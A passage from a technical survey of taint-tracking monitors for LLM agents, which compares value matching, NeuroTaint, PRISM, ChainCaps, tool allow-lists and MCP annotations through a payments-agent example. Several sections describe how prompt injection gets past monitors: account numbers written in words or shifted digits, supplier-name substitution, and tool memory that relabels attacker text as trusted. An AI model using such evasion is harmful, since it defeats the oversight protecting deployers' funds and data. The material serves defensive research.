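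The registered calculations let the monitor recognise some values that the model has derived rather than copied. In the paper's example, a rule assigns an income of 175,000 dollars to the "premium" product tier. The monitor then blocks a marketing call containing "premium" if the customer's income may not be used for marketing. However, it cannot determine whether the model chose the word because of the income.

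The paper tests the monitor on calls built from 12 of its synthetic sessions. The monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied a full profile. In a second set, it blocked nine prohibited calls and ran three permitted ones. The paper presents these results as a check that the code works, not as an estimate of how often the monitor would stop a real leak. The calls contained exact copies, which are the easiest case for this method.

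### Why matching misses real influence

A text search can fail if the argument differs in any way from the text in the email. The table shows cases in which Halden's email determines an amount but doesn't contain it in the form that the model writes.

| Text in the email | Amount the model writes | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "The total is 1,200 dollars." | 1,080 | multiplied by the exchange rate |
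| "Der Betrag ist zwölfhundert Dollar." | 1,200 | translated the words into digits |
| "Please pay the same as in March." | 950 | looked up an earlier payment |

In the last case, the amount comes from the company's own payment records, so even a perfect search for rewritten text would find nothing. A search also finds nothing when the model paraphrases its sources in a longer argument, such as a summary of three emails.

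An attacker who writes the email can cause this deliberately. The email can give an account number in words, or with every digit increased by one, and tell the model how to convert it back. A monitor could try more conversions, but the attacker needs only one that the model can perform and the monitor doesn't try.

Matching therefore *under-approximates* influence, meaning it misses some real cases. It also counts some that aren't real. If the user types 1,080 and the email happens to contain the same number, the monitor will find a match and label the user's own figure untrusted.

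### Estimating influence with NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* introduces NeuroTaint, a system that looks for evidence of influence even when none of the original text remains. NeuroTaint tests separately for explicit and implicit flows, which the paper calls explicit and implicit *propagation*.

As the agent works, NeuroTaint records a graph of its tool calls. It saves the taint labels along with anything the agent writes to long-term memory, so it can still connect a document from one session to an action in another. For each sink call, it then takes the untrusted sources that lead to the call and applies four tests for explicit propagation:

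1. It appends a unique random string to each untrusted result as it arrives. If that string turns up in the sink's arguments, the confidence score is 1.
2. It measures how much text the source and the argument share, relative to the shorter of the two. A share of 0.15 is normally enough.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and compares the directions of the vectors. A similarity of 0.60 is normally enough, or 0.85 if the source came from memory.
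4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares each one with the argument, because a single malicious paragraph barely affects the meaning of a whole page.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint checks for implicit propagation. It replaces the untrusted result with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports an influence. With several sources, it repeats this check for each one.

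The model that answers also states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. According to the paper, this score is self-reported and not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten such answers are right. The boundary rule also doesn't take a confidence score as input. To use one, a monitor would have to pick a cutoff and treat everything below it as trusted, which would give uncertain cases the label T.

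### How NeuroTaint performed

TaintBench was built to record whether untrusted data influenced what an agent did, because existing benchmarks record only whether the agent did something unsafe. It has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source is supposed to influence the sink, and in the rest, both may appear but the source should have no influence. Two authors reviewed every scenario before testing. Each scenario was run five times with gpt-4.1-mini as the agent and counted as a detection if NeuroTaint raised an alarm in at least three runs.

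NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. Of the 13 it missed, ten involved content that the agent had reworded repeatedly or stored and retrieved later, and three were implicit.

Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms on TaintBench came from harmless scenarios in which the sink's content shares a topic with the untrusted source but does not come from it. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 of these scenarios, but in only two of the other 186 harmless ones. A test of similar meaning cannot distinguish an argument that came from an email from one that is only about the same subject. This is a serious weakness for the payments agent, because an invoice and a legitimate payment to the same supplier will usually resemble each other.

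The test set-up may also make these figures look better than they should. The evaluation raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for "safe-control" policies. If these policies cover the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint was hardest to trigger where an alarm would have been wrong, and a deployer who cannot tell in advance which scenarios are harmless should expect more false alarms.

The FIDES baseline, which implements Costa and colleagues' system, found 108 of the 200 influences and raised 106 false alarms. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. If a source has the label U, a context label marks every later call in the conversation, so it would not miss that source's influence there. The misses therefore come from the baseline's implementation or its source labels, and they are not evidence against Algorithm 5.

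NeuroTaint also found fewer of the influences when the agent's model was changed to claude-opus-4-6, 54.7% instead of 93.5%. The paper suggests that stronger models refuse some attacks before reaching the sink. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as influences, so the drop reflects both attacks that NeuroTaint missed and attacks that never happened.

NeuroTaint analyses a run after it has finished. It takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and uses 457 tokens per question about implicit influence. These requirements are low enough for an audit, but an audit can detect a fraudulent payment only after the company has made it. To prevent the payment, the monitor would have to make the agent wait for an answer before each sink call.

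### Telling influence from random variation

Another way to test for influence is to change an input, run the model again and compare the results. Dong and colleagues show that this test can easily mislead. They gave two models otherwise identical prompts with three different customer incomes and repeated each prompt five times. The policy said that income must not affect the arguments.

Income had no statistically significant effect on the arguments. They differed in 58 of 60 comparisons between different incomes, but also in all 120 comparisons between repeated runs with the same income, mostly because the model worded its free text differently each time. The product tier, the field most likely to reveal the income, was "standard" in all 60 calls.

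Another 30 calls checked that the test could detect an effect. In these calls, the policy told the model to choose the tier by income, and the tier followed the income every time. A monitor that used this method would need several runs with each version of the input to tell whether a change was due to the email or to chance. NeuroTaint avoids the repeated runs by asking a model for a prediction, but its result depends on how well one model can predict another.

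### Does tainting every model reply cause too many false positives?

In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study ordinary programs that call a language model, where an analyser must decide whether the model's reply carries its prompt's taint. They write that marking every reply as tainted either "floods developers with false positives" or hides real bugs, but their measurements support a narrower conclusion.

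Researchers took prompts from Python programs on GitHub, filled in plausible values for the variable parts and ran them. This produced 8,119 pairs, each containing one variable part and the model's output. Three language models then classified every pair using a set of 25 labels, which range from exact copying through paraphrase and summary to no visible effect. Their labels agreed well beyond chance (Fleiss' κ = 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). The variable part had some effect on the output in 93% of pairs. An analyser that treats a model's output as dependent on everything in the prompt will therefore usually be right.

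The high false-positive rate comes from a second test of whether an attacker who controlled one variable part could influence a particular dangerous operation later in the program. Human reviewers judged this possible in 110 of 353 cases. The table gives the results of three methods, with Xu and colleagues' system, PRISM, in the last row.

| Method | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of real flows found |
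|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm in every case | 31.2% | 100% |
| Ask a language model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% |

Raising an alarm in every case produced 243 false positives. This method ignores both the model's behaviour and whether the program passes the model's output to the dangerous operation. By the paper's counts, at most 38 of the 243 cases could have involved a variable part that the model ignored. The rest, at least 84%, must have another cause, such as program code that sends the output somewhere harmless. The test is therefore little evidence of how many false positives come from tainting model replies alone.

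PRISM makes both checks. It raises no alarm if the labels indicate that the variable part had no effect. Otherwise, a language model traces the output through the program. The percentages in the table imply about 7 missed flows and 39 false positives, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each.

These results apply only loosely to agents. A tool call usually passes the model's output straight to the tool, with no program code in between to rule out false positives. On the other hand, programmers put a variable into a prompt because the model needs it, while an agent's conversation fills up with results that matter for only one step. An email may also affect only one argument of a call. The share of arguments that really depend on a given message could be well below 93%, but the study doesn't measure it.

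PRISM is also sound only if its labels are right, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned the labels after observing outputs for ordinary values, but a model that ignores an ordinary value may still follow an instruction that an attacker puts in its place. Test runs of an opaque tool have the same limit.

### The three methods compared

| Method | Missed flows | False positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
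| Context label (Costa and colleagues) | none through the model, if everything it receives has a correct label | any harmless sensitive call after the first untrusted message | one join per message |
| Value matching (zeptoclaw; Dong and colleagues) | values that the model rewrites, calculates or looks up; zeptoclaw also misses copied fragments | chance matches, especially with short values | a text search before each checked call |
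| Estimated influence (NeuroTaint) | 13 of 200 | 16 of 200, including all 14 same-topic cases | 0.25 seconds per unit, plus 457 tokens per question about implicit influence |
| Estimated influence (PRISM) | about 7 of 110 | about 39 of 243 | three models to label each prompt and one to trace the code |

Only the context label keeps the boundary rule sound. The rule needs argument labels that are never too low, and both matching and estimation sometimes label an argument T when untrusted data shaped it. A monitor can still use them safely if it keeps the context label and uses a match only as extra information, for example to show the person approving a payment which email contains the account number. If it lowers the label when there is no match, an attacker can get a payment through by writing the account number in a form the search misses.

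## What it means to put a tool on an allow-list

In run B, the monitor blocked a harmless payment because nobody had described convert_currency. The company could put the service on an allow-list, but that can mean any of four exemptions:

- **No added taint:** the tool passes on the taint of its inputs but adds none of its own.
- **Named inputs:** only the inputs that the deployer names affect the output.
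- **Trusted output:** the output is T whatever went in.
- **Permitted call:** the tool may run with tainted arguments.

To compare them, suppose the payments agent now writes its whole plan before it opens any email, as agents do in *SPA*. The user types "Pay Halden's latest invoice", and the plan is to read the amount from the email, convert it, look up the account and pay. The plan depends only on the user's words, so every request has the label T. A program copies each value into the next call, so the monitor can trace every argument to its source. If the model had read the email before choosing its calls, the request to pay would have the label U, and the strict policy would block it regardless of which exemption convert_currency had.

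### No added taint

Here the deployer declares that everything the tool reads besides its arguments is trusted. The labels of stored data drop out of the boundary rule:

ℓ_result = ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

If the user types 1,200 dollars, convert_currency now returns 1,080 labeled T, and the payment in run B goes through. If the 1,200 comes from Halden's email, the result is still labeled U, and the monitor still blocks the payment.

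If the declaration is true, the boundary rule stays sound, because τ(x) = T for every stored item x that the tool may read. Joining T to a label leaves the label unchanged, so the shorter formula gives the same result as the full rule with an accurate read set.

The declaration is false if the service takes its exchange rate from a public page that anyone can edit. An attacker who changed the rate from 0.90 to 9.00 would turn the user's 1,200 dollars into 10,800 euros, and the monitor would label that figure T. The company made the same kind of declaration about directory_lookup when it marked the directory T. That declaration would become false if suppliers could change their own bank details through a web form.

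### Named inputs

A deployer can also declare that only some of the arguments affect the result. If D is the set of their positions, the rule becomes

ℓ_result = ℓ_call ⊔ (the join of ℓᵢ for every i in D) ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₖ).

If convert_currency accepts a memo and never uses it, the company can leave the memo out of D. A memo from an email then no longer taints an amount that the user typed. The exemption assumes that changing the memo can never change the result, which would stop being true if the service began to accept discount codes in the memo.

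For directory_lookup, D should include the supplier's name, because the name determines which account number the tool returns. A deployer could easily leave it out, since every account number comes from the company's directory. Suppose the deployer does so and the plan takes the name from the email. A dishonest supplier who is also in the directory can write an email that looks like Halden's invoice but gives the dishonest supplier's name. The tool then returns a genuine account number with the label T, and the money goes to the wrong company.

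Named inputs have no effect on a monitor that uses Algorithm 5 of Costa and colleagues, because the request and all the arguments carry the context label. Leaving out an argument therefore does not lower the join.

### Trusted output

The simplest formula is

ℓ_result = T.

If Halden's email asks for 12,000 dollars, convert_currency returns 10,800 euros with the label T, and the company pays it. The email determined the amount, but the monitor has discarded the record of that. If the tool also writes to storage, step 5 of the boundary rule assigns T to the items the tool may write as well.

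"No added taint" and "named inputs" are factual claims about influence that somebody with the tool's code could check. "Trusted output" is an endorsement, because the deployer accepts the influence and judges it harmless. This assumes that every value the tool can return is safe to use, whoever chose the inputs. The assumption fails for `convert_currency`, which can return any number. It is more defensible for `directory_lookup`, which can return only accounts that the finance staff have entered. The company would be accepting the risk that an email causes a payment to the wrong supplier, but it would rule out payments to a stranger.

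### Permitted call

The permitted-call exemption changes the policy check in step 2 and leaves the labels alone. For an exempt tool, the monitor drops the strict policy's condition:

ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

The monitor then labels the result as usual. The company has already exempted convert_currency and directory_lookup in this way. In run A, convert_currency ran with an amount from the email, and the monitor labeled its result U.

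Putting a tool on an allow-list assumes that untrusted data can safely control every effect of running it. A currency conversion changes nothing at the company, though it sends the arguments to a remote server, which matters for confidentiality. The assumption would fail for directory_lookup if a new version accepted a replacement account number and saved it. An email could then cause the tool to overwrite Halden's entry, and the directory would keep its label T if the company had not updated the tool's write set.

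Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer toolkit, includes a likely example of this exemption. An agent that sorts GitHub issues has tools for reading issues, posting comments, and reading and writing files, but only read_issue is listed in a setting called allow_untrusted_tools. The setting's name suggests that the agent may read another issue after it has read untrusted text, though the text of that issue remains untrusted.

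The table gives the label of convert_currency's result under each treatment. pay_invoice runs only where the label is T.

| Treatment | User's amount, no memo | User's amount, memo from the email | Amount from the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | U | U | U |
| No added taint | T | U | U |
| No added taint, and the memo does not count | T | T | U |
| Trusted output | T | T | T |
| Permitted call only | U | U | U |

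### What zeptoclaw's list exempts

Zeptoclaw's configuration includes a list called trusted_tools, which is empty by default. The code treats output from tools on this list as trusted, although a comment in the code describes them as "exempt from automatic external-tool tainting", which suggests only that no taint is added.

The function that labels a result has no access to the tool's arguments or their labels, so it cannot pass on their taint. The output of a listed plugin therefore lacks the *ExternalNetwork* label, even when the plugin has processed a web page.

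Suppose the agent gives a web page containing a malicious command to a listed plugin that shortens text, and the plugin returns only the command. zeptoclaw doesn't label this output, so the agent can run the command in a shell. If the plugin weren't listed, the module would have stored the shortened text and blocked the command.

Three limits make the exemption narrower than complete trust:

- The module keeps the text it stored from earlier tools. If the plugin returns a short web page unchanged, a shell command that contains the whole page still matches the copy from the web tool.
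- The search for passwords and access keys still covers the output of listed tools.
- The list cannot exempt the three built-in web tools.

Adding a tool to the `trusted_tools` allow-list does not exempt its calls from the sink check, because the function that performs this check never reads the list. Adding the shell tool, for example, would not let tainted commands through.

One of the module's tests exempts a tool called google_cli_read_mail and confirms that an email body then has no *ExternalNetwork* label. The test only checks that the setting works, but it also shows that the module accepts an exemption for a tool whose output strangers can write. The list stores only tool names, so an exemption still applies after the code behind a name changes.

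### The opposite default in program analysis

Code analysers have long relied on declarations like these, called summaries or models, for library functions whose code they don't follow. A summary specifies which inputs of a function can taint which outputs, so it serves the same purpose as named inputs. But the default differs when there is no summary. In CodeQL, according to *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, "A call without a summary propagates nothing."

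The boundary rule treats an undescribed tool's output as U, which can block a harmless payment, whereas CodeQL treats an undescribed function's output as clean, which can hide a real vulnerability. The paper describes CodeQL's default as a deliberate trade of soundness for precision and the ability to analyse large programs. A program may call a very large number of library functions, and developers may stop reading alarms if too many are false. The payments agent has only four tools, so describing all of them is feasible.

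The study measured how easily code changes can hide a flow from CodeQL. The researchers started with 172 flows that CodeQL detects in real vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. They gave a language model the alert and asked it to rewrite one function as a plausible maintenance change while keeping the vulnerability. The model had no information about CodeQL's internals. With three attempts per flow, it silenced the alert for 26.2% of them, at about 51 cents each. When the researchers asked the same model to refactor the same functions without showing it the alert, it silenced none.

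In one example, a program builds a shell command by joining pieces of text with a vertical bar. CodeQL's query for this vulnerability recognises the join function only when the separator is a single space, so it stops tracking the attacker's text at the join.

Of the 70 rewrites that silenced an alert, 64 used a gap in the summary of a function that CodeQL already models. In 43 cases, the gap was in the summary of the standard constructor for web addresses, which carries taint to the query part of the address but not to the path. Because this one gap accounts for most of the result, the study doesn't establish how common such errors are across all summaries, but it does show that a summary can be right about one output and wrong about another. Naming inputs for a tool carries the same risk. Of the silencing rewrites that a second analyser, ODGen, could handle, 74% also silenced ODGen, so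 the gaps weren't peculiar to CodeQL.

### Rules that pass taint on or remove it

Zhang and colleagues designed the Mystra language for writing such summaries. Its *propagate* action passes taint from named inputs to an output. For a function that joins strings, the rule propagates taint from every piece to the result. The *clear* action removes taint from the result, so it has the same formula as trusted output. An opaque operation with no rule propagates no taint, as in CodeQL.

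Mystra's rule for startsWith, which checks whether a text begins with certain characters, uses *clear*. The stated reason is that the true-or-false answer contains nothing from the text. But whoever writes the text also controls the answer, so the rule misses the same implicit flow that a tracker following only copied data would miss.

The paper's guarantee covers only explicit flows. Taint from each modelled source will reach the sinks it should if the rules include every explicit dependency of the opaque operations that a program runs. With 303 lines of hand-written rules refined through tests, the paper's analyser detected 471 of 493 known vulnerabilities and raised no alarms on 141 patched packages.

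The authors also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, write rules for 32 patterns of behaviour across 56 library functions. The rules for all 32 patterns compiled at the first attempt, but those for only 19 behaved correctly when the analyser ran them. After one round of feedback from those runs, the rules for 29 did. A deployer who accepted the first draft because it compiled would have had wrong rules for 13 patterns. The model also wrote the tests, so they could contain the same mistakes as the rules.

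### Checking a summary against the code

If a tool's code is available, a deployer can try to prove a summary of its taint flows as well as test it. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, use a language model to generate a precise candidate summary and then try to prove it sound. They start from the most general summary, in which every input taints every output. This summary is always sound, for the same reason as the boundary rule, so the checker must prove only that the flows left out of the candidate are impossible.

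Their example is a function in the Go language that takes a log and a web request, writes part of the request to the log and returns an error message if the request is empty. Go functions can modify some of the objects they receive, so the log and the request can also be outputs. The model's summary contains one flow, from the request to the log. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the three flows that the summary rules out: from the request to the error, from the log to the error, and from the log back to the request.
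2. It finds that the error is always a constant, which eliminates the two flows to the error.
3. It cannot immediately rule out the flow from the log to the request, because its quick analysis suspects that a parsing function modifies the request.
4. It works out how general the summary of each inner function can be without allowing that flow. The parser never receives the log, so the most general summary will do and the checker can skip its complicated code.
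5. It proves that the logging function never modifies the request, which completes the proof.

Researchers used 97 model-written summaries from six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods they cover. With the summaries, their analyser proved nine security properties on which it had previously run out of time. The proven summaries caused no new false positives.

These proofs don't cover implicit flows. In the example, whoever sends the request determines whether the function returns an error, but the checker accepts a summary with no flow from the request to the error. By the same standard, the supplier's name might not count as an input to directory_lookup. A monitor that uses such a proof to lower labels would need a stricter check.

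The proofs also assume that the program has no unsafe memory operations, no conflicting access to shared data, and no code that inspects or changes its own structure. The deployer has to repeat the proofs whenever the application changes. The method could help with a tool the company wrote itself, but not with convert_currency, whose code is on somebody else's server.

### Permissions that can only shrink

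The trusted-output exemption is dangerous because one setting can cancel the taint of every input. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose ordinary tool declarations cannot do this. Each value carries a *budget*, the set of sinks it may still reach. A sink is an operation with a scope, such as writing files in a particular folder or sending data to a particular address. Permission for a folder includes everything inside it.

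The deployer assigns an initial budget Init(o) to every source o. Each tool has a *manifest*, a declaration that lists the effects it can have and an upper limit, Pass(t), on the budget of anything it returns. When a tool t turns the values x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the monitor sets

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

The output may reach only sinks that the tool's manifest and all of its inputs allow. In the paper's example, an agent summarizes public news together with a salary spreadsheet that it may only display to the user. The summary inherits this restriction, so the agent can show it to the user but cannot email it outside the company.

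The formula for a tool's output budget is the join applied to a different kind of label, where a smaller budget is more restrictive. If Pass(t) contains every sink, the tool adds no restrictions of its own, but its output keeps the restrictions of its inputs. This is the no-added-taint exemption. The manifest cannot mark a tool's output as trusted, because the formula always includes the inputs' budgets. To restore a permission, someone must issue a signed, single-use token that is valid for one request and one history of the data.

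Before a call with an effect, the monitor derives the sink the call needs, Req(t, a), from the tool t and its arguments a. The call may proceed only if that sink is in the budget of every value that contributed to the arguments. The monitor also applies a conversation-wide budget, which works like a context label.

Theorem 3.1, on *non-amplification*, states that if the monitor allows a call without a token, then

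Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every source o that contributed to the arguments.

In the proof, a value starts at its source with the budget Init(o), and each tool can only remove sinks from that budget. Any sink still in the budget at the end must have been there at the start, so no sequence of tools can give data a permission that its source lacked.

Pass(t) matters most when a tool returns something that did not come from its arguments. If convert_currency adds a stranger's text to its result and its manifest allows every sink, no source budget restricts that text. Jiang and colleagues therefore assume that manifests are trustworthy and that the monitor can observe the relevant data movements. They exclude implicit flows through the model's hidden state.

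### How well ChainCaps worked

The ChainCaps evaluation used 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 without, and each task was run three times with and without the monitor. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a sink outside its budget or the agent used the data to authorise one. The agents completed every harmless task without the monitor.

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
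|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Most of the remaining attacks used commands connected in a shell, a script that the agent wrote and ran later, or indirect injection. Scripts and shells can move data without the monitor observing it. The authors built the tasks to concentrate on dangerous combinations of tools, so the rates without ChainCaps are not estimates of how often ordinary agents leak data.

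The harmless tasks in the main test may also have been easy for the monitor. In a separate set of difficult harmless scenarios, it wrongly blocked 45%. Resetting the conversation's budget between tasks reduced this to 20%. The median processing time was 0.13 milliseconds per call.

The authors also replayed recorded runs through simplified versions of two other defences. Depending on the model, ChainCaps blocked 24.4% to 63.1% of the runs. A version of FIDES with one simple label per value blocked 7.7% to 24.4%, and a version of PFI, which isolates tool calls from each other, blocked 3.0% to 13.7%. Each percentage matches a whole number of runs out of 168, the total number of attack runs per model. The percentages therefore probably include runs in which the model never attempted the attack, which would explain why even ChainCaps appears to block so few.

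The comparison favours budgets partly because the tasks depend on which sinks a value may reach. A single secret-or-public label cannot express that a salary may go to the screen but not into an email. With m independent sinks, there are 2ᵐ possible sets of permissions, and a budget can represent any of them with m yes-or-no entries. The paper acknowledges that richer label systems could do the same.

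When the authors removed the intersection rule, the share of attacks blocked in another replay test fell by 17 percentage points. Removing the conversation's budget reduced it by 7. The quality of the manifests made a much larger difference:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

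The naive manifests blocked about a quarter of the attacks and half of the legitimate work. Better manifests blocked more attacks and less legitimate work, so this isn't a trade-off between security and convenience. Attacks get through when whoever writes the manifest forgets a sink, and ordinary tasks are blocked when a budget is too small. The sweep may have been small, since 90.9% and 27.3% match 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, but the difference between naive and expert manifests is still too large to be explained by one or two unusual cases.

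### Who writes the declarations

Someone has to write these descriptions for every tool. Tim Kellogg proposed a much simpler scheme in which a tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. According to *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025), Kellogg called the work of labeling every tool and data input "The Chore". The two colors identify sources and sinks, but they don't show whether a tool passes on its inputs' taint.

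Microsoft describes three ways to obtain labels for tools that use MCP. The tool's own server has the most information, since it can label each result according to the data it used. Microsoft and GitHub added this to GitHub's server, which labels files and issues from public repositories untrusted and public, and those from private repositories trusted and private. The rule is easy to apply, but if a colleague pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server will label the stranger's text trusted.

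Most servers don't supply labels, so Microsoft also built a gateway that sits between the agent and an ordinary server. For each tool, a developer specifies the structure of the result, writes a Python function that computes the result's labels from those of the arguments, and writes or selects a policy. The function can express named inputs, trusted output or no added taint. A mistake in it has the same consequences as a mistake in a manifest.

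The least work comes from reusing the *annotations* that MCP servers can attach to their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists four yes-or-no hints and what a client should assume when they are missing:

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive? | yes |
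| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| openWorldHint | Does it interact with outside entities? | yes |

These defaults are cautious, like the boundary rule. Microsoft suggests that a client could permit every call to a read-only tool with no outside contact. When handling results, a client could assume that every argument may affect the output and label anything from an open-world tool as untrusted. A tool that claims to have no outside contact then adds no taint.

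openWorldHint is a poor substitute for a statement about trust. "Outside" can mean beyond the company's network or beyond the local machine, so two developers could answer differently for directory_lookup. A mailbox server might reasonably claim a closed domain because it reads only the company's own mailbox, yet that mailbox is full of messages from strangers. None of the hints identifies which arguments affect the result, so a server cannot use them to declare named inputs.

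Clients also have to decide whether to believe a server's annotations, which describe how its tools behave. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol's developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

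A client can safely act on a warning from any server, because a false warning only causes unnecessary caution. But skipping a check because of a hint is safe only if the hint is true, and the blog points out that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway. Where a deployer needs a guarantee, the blog recommends network controls or sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. Most clients treat the decision to install a server as sufficient reason to trust it.

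The blog lists five open proposals that may lead to better annotations. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, and was still a draft in March 2026. A working group is also considering annotations on individual results, which would let a server label one email differently from another.

Declarations also go out of date. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that has announced support for change notifications *should* send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. The notification does not include what changed, so the client has to fetch the descriptions again and compare them with the ones the deployer approved. If the company behind convert_currency changes its source of exchange rates but keeps the same description, the tool list does not change and the exemption stays in force.

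## Hidden state and hidden effects inside tools

The boundary rule is conservative about the inputs it counts, but it can miss an input that nobody listed. A tool may keep text from one call and use it in a later one, which can give an attacker's text the label T. It may also send data to an outside service while it runs, without any sign of this in its result. The monitor can't observe either behavior.

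### Untrusted text that returns two calls later

Suppose the payments company adds format_account(supplier, account), a closed program that checks a domestic account number and rewrites it in international format. To save time, it stores each answer under the supplier's name and checks for a stored answer before reading the number it has just received. The flaw is accidental. The company doesn't know about the stored answers and has given the tool the no-added-taint exemption, so the monitor labels each result based only on the request and the arguments.

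The agent writes its plan before it opens any email, so every request has the label T. The user asks it to check the account number in an email that claims to be from Halden, and then to pay Halden 1,080 euros at the account on file. An attacker wrote the email and put their own account number in it. After read_email returns, the agent makes four calls:

| Call | Argument labels | Outcome, counting only the request and arguments | Outcome, with the memory in the read and write sets |
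|---|---|---|---|
| 1. format_account(Halden Paper, account from the email) | T, U | U | U |
| 2. directory_lookup(Halden Paper) | T | T | T |
| 3. format_account(Halden Paper, account on file) | T, T | T | U |
| 4. pay_invoice(result of call 3, 1,080) | label from call 3, T | runs and pays the attacker | blocked |

In call 3, the program finds Halden's name in its memory and returns the attacker's number. The request and both arguments are trusted, so the monitor labels the number T.

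The full boundary rule gives U in call 3 only if the company has listed the memory in the tool's read set. The memory must also be in the write set, because call 1 raises its label to U. If the company listed it only in the read set, the memory would keep its initial label, and the payment would go through if that label were T.

The exemption created this gap. Without it, the monitor would have labeled every result U and blocked the payment.

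A context label would stop this theft within one conversation, since the model has read the email before call 3. It would not help if call 1 happened on Monday and the other calls in a new conversation on Tuesday, because the context label would start again at T while the program still had the attacker's number. *Ghost in the Agent* identifies such delayed reuse, across steps or sessions, as one of the ways untrusted input spreads through agents. Two tools can also share a store, so that one saves the text and the other returns it.

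Aun and colleagues produced the confidentiality version of this error in CaMeL, a defence that runs an agent's plan in its own interpreter and labels each tool's reply. They used hand-written plans and no language model. A tool received the body of a private email in its first call and returned it in its second. CaMeL labelled the second reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked an attempt to send the same text directly. The error occurs only if the deployer has declared the tool free of side effects. Without that declaration, CaMeL's default policy blocked the first call.

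The researchers had no code for FIDES, so they relied on Costa and colleagues' paper. They describe FIDES as labeling replies mainly from the tool's identity and the current call's inputs. That description omits the read set, but Algorithm 4 would also fail if a tool had undeclared memory.

### Invocation purity and its two failures

Aun and colleagues call the broken assumption *invocation purity*. In general terms, it means that what a call sends or returns depends only on data accounted for in that call. Their own version concerns secrets and requires that a call send each destination only data that the destination may see. A tool can violate this in two ways:

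- **State carried across calls.** A document-scanning tool receives a salary sheet in one call. In a later call, it sends an invoice to an outside scanning service and adds the salary sheet. The service may see invoices but not salaries.
- **Items mixed within a call.** One call contains both the invoice and the salary sheet, because the agent may read both. The tool sends both to the scanning service, which may see only the invoice.

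Starting a new process for each call removes the carried state but does not separate items within a call. Correct labels on results don't prevent the mixing either, because the data leaks through a request the tool sends while running. The monitor never receives that request, so it never labels it.

Restricting where a tool may connect doesn't stop it from leaking data through a permitted destination. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta, limits the files and destinations available to a tool. In tests, its stronger configurations blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted server. But a tool that kept documents from earlier calls still leaked them through a permitted scanning service in all three trials of each of the seven configurations.

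The study measures disclosure, not integrity. It excludes harmful commands sent to a permitted destination, such as a request to delete a file, and doesn't test whether untrusted text can steer a payment. Its remedy is still relevant to format_account because it moves a tool's memory outside the tool and labels that memory.

### Disposable copies with limited data

The remedy, *germline execution*, controls what data a tool's code receives, without judging whether the code is honest. The name comes from August Weismann's theory of heredity, because nothing that a running copy acquires passes back to the process from which later copies start. A call that holds both the invoice and the salary sheet works as follows:

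1. At installation, the platform starts a clean process called the germline. It loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. Before the call, a planner groups the recipients by the items each may see. It reads labels and permissions but not the contents of the items. Here the scanning service may see the invoice, and the agent, which will receive the result, may see both documents.
3. A trusted program called the broker checks that the germline is still free of user data and duplicates it once for each group.
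4. The scanning service's copy runs first. It receives the invoice, along with the name of the salary sheet but none of its contents. The broker delivers this copy's request to the service.
5. The agent's copy runs next, with both documents. The broker never delivers its request to the service. It compares the request with the one from the first copy, and if they match, it supplies the recorded reply.
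6. The agent receives the second copy's result. The broker destroys each copy when it has finished.

Any hidden code still runs, but the only copy that can reach the scanning service has no salary sheet to send. If the two requests differ, the broker records the difference as possible evidence against the tool and can later rerun the code to find the cause.

Honest tools often need to remember something, such as a login token. The broker stores this state outside the copies, in separate slots for different sets of permissions. Each entry carries the labels of everything that the copy writing it had received. A later copy receives the whole slot for its permissions, and its result includes the slot's label whether or not the code used the contents:

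ℓ_result = (labels of the items received) ⊔ (labels of the replies received) ⊔ (label of the slot).

In one test, a call stored a personnel record, and a later call with only public inputs returned it. The result carried the personnel label, so the policy blocked its transfer to a public destination. With the slot labels switched off, the policy allowed the transfer.

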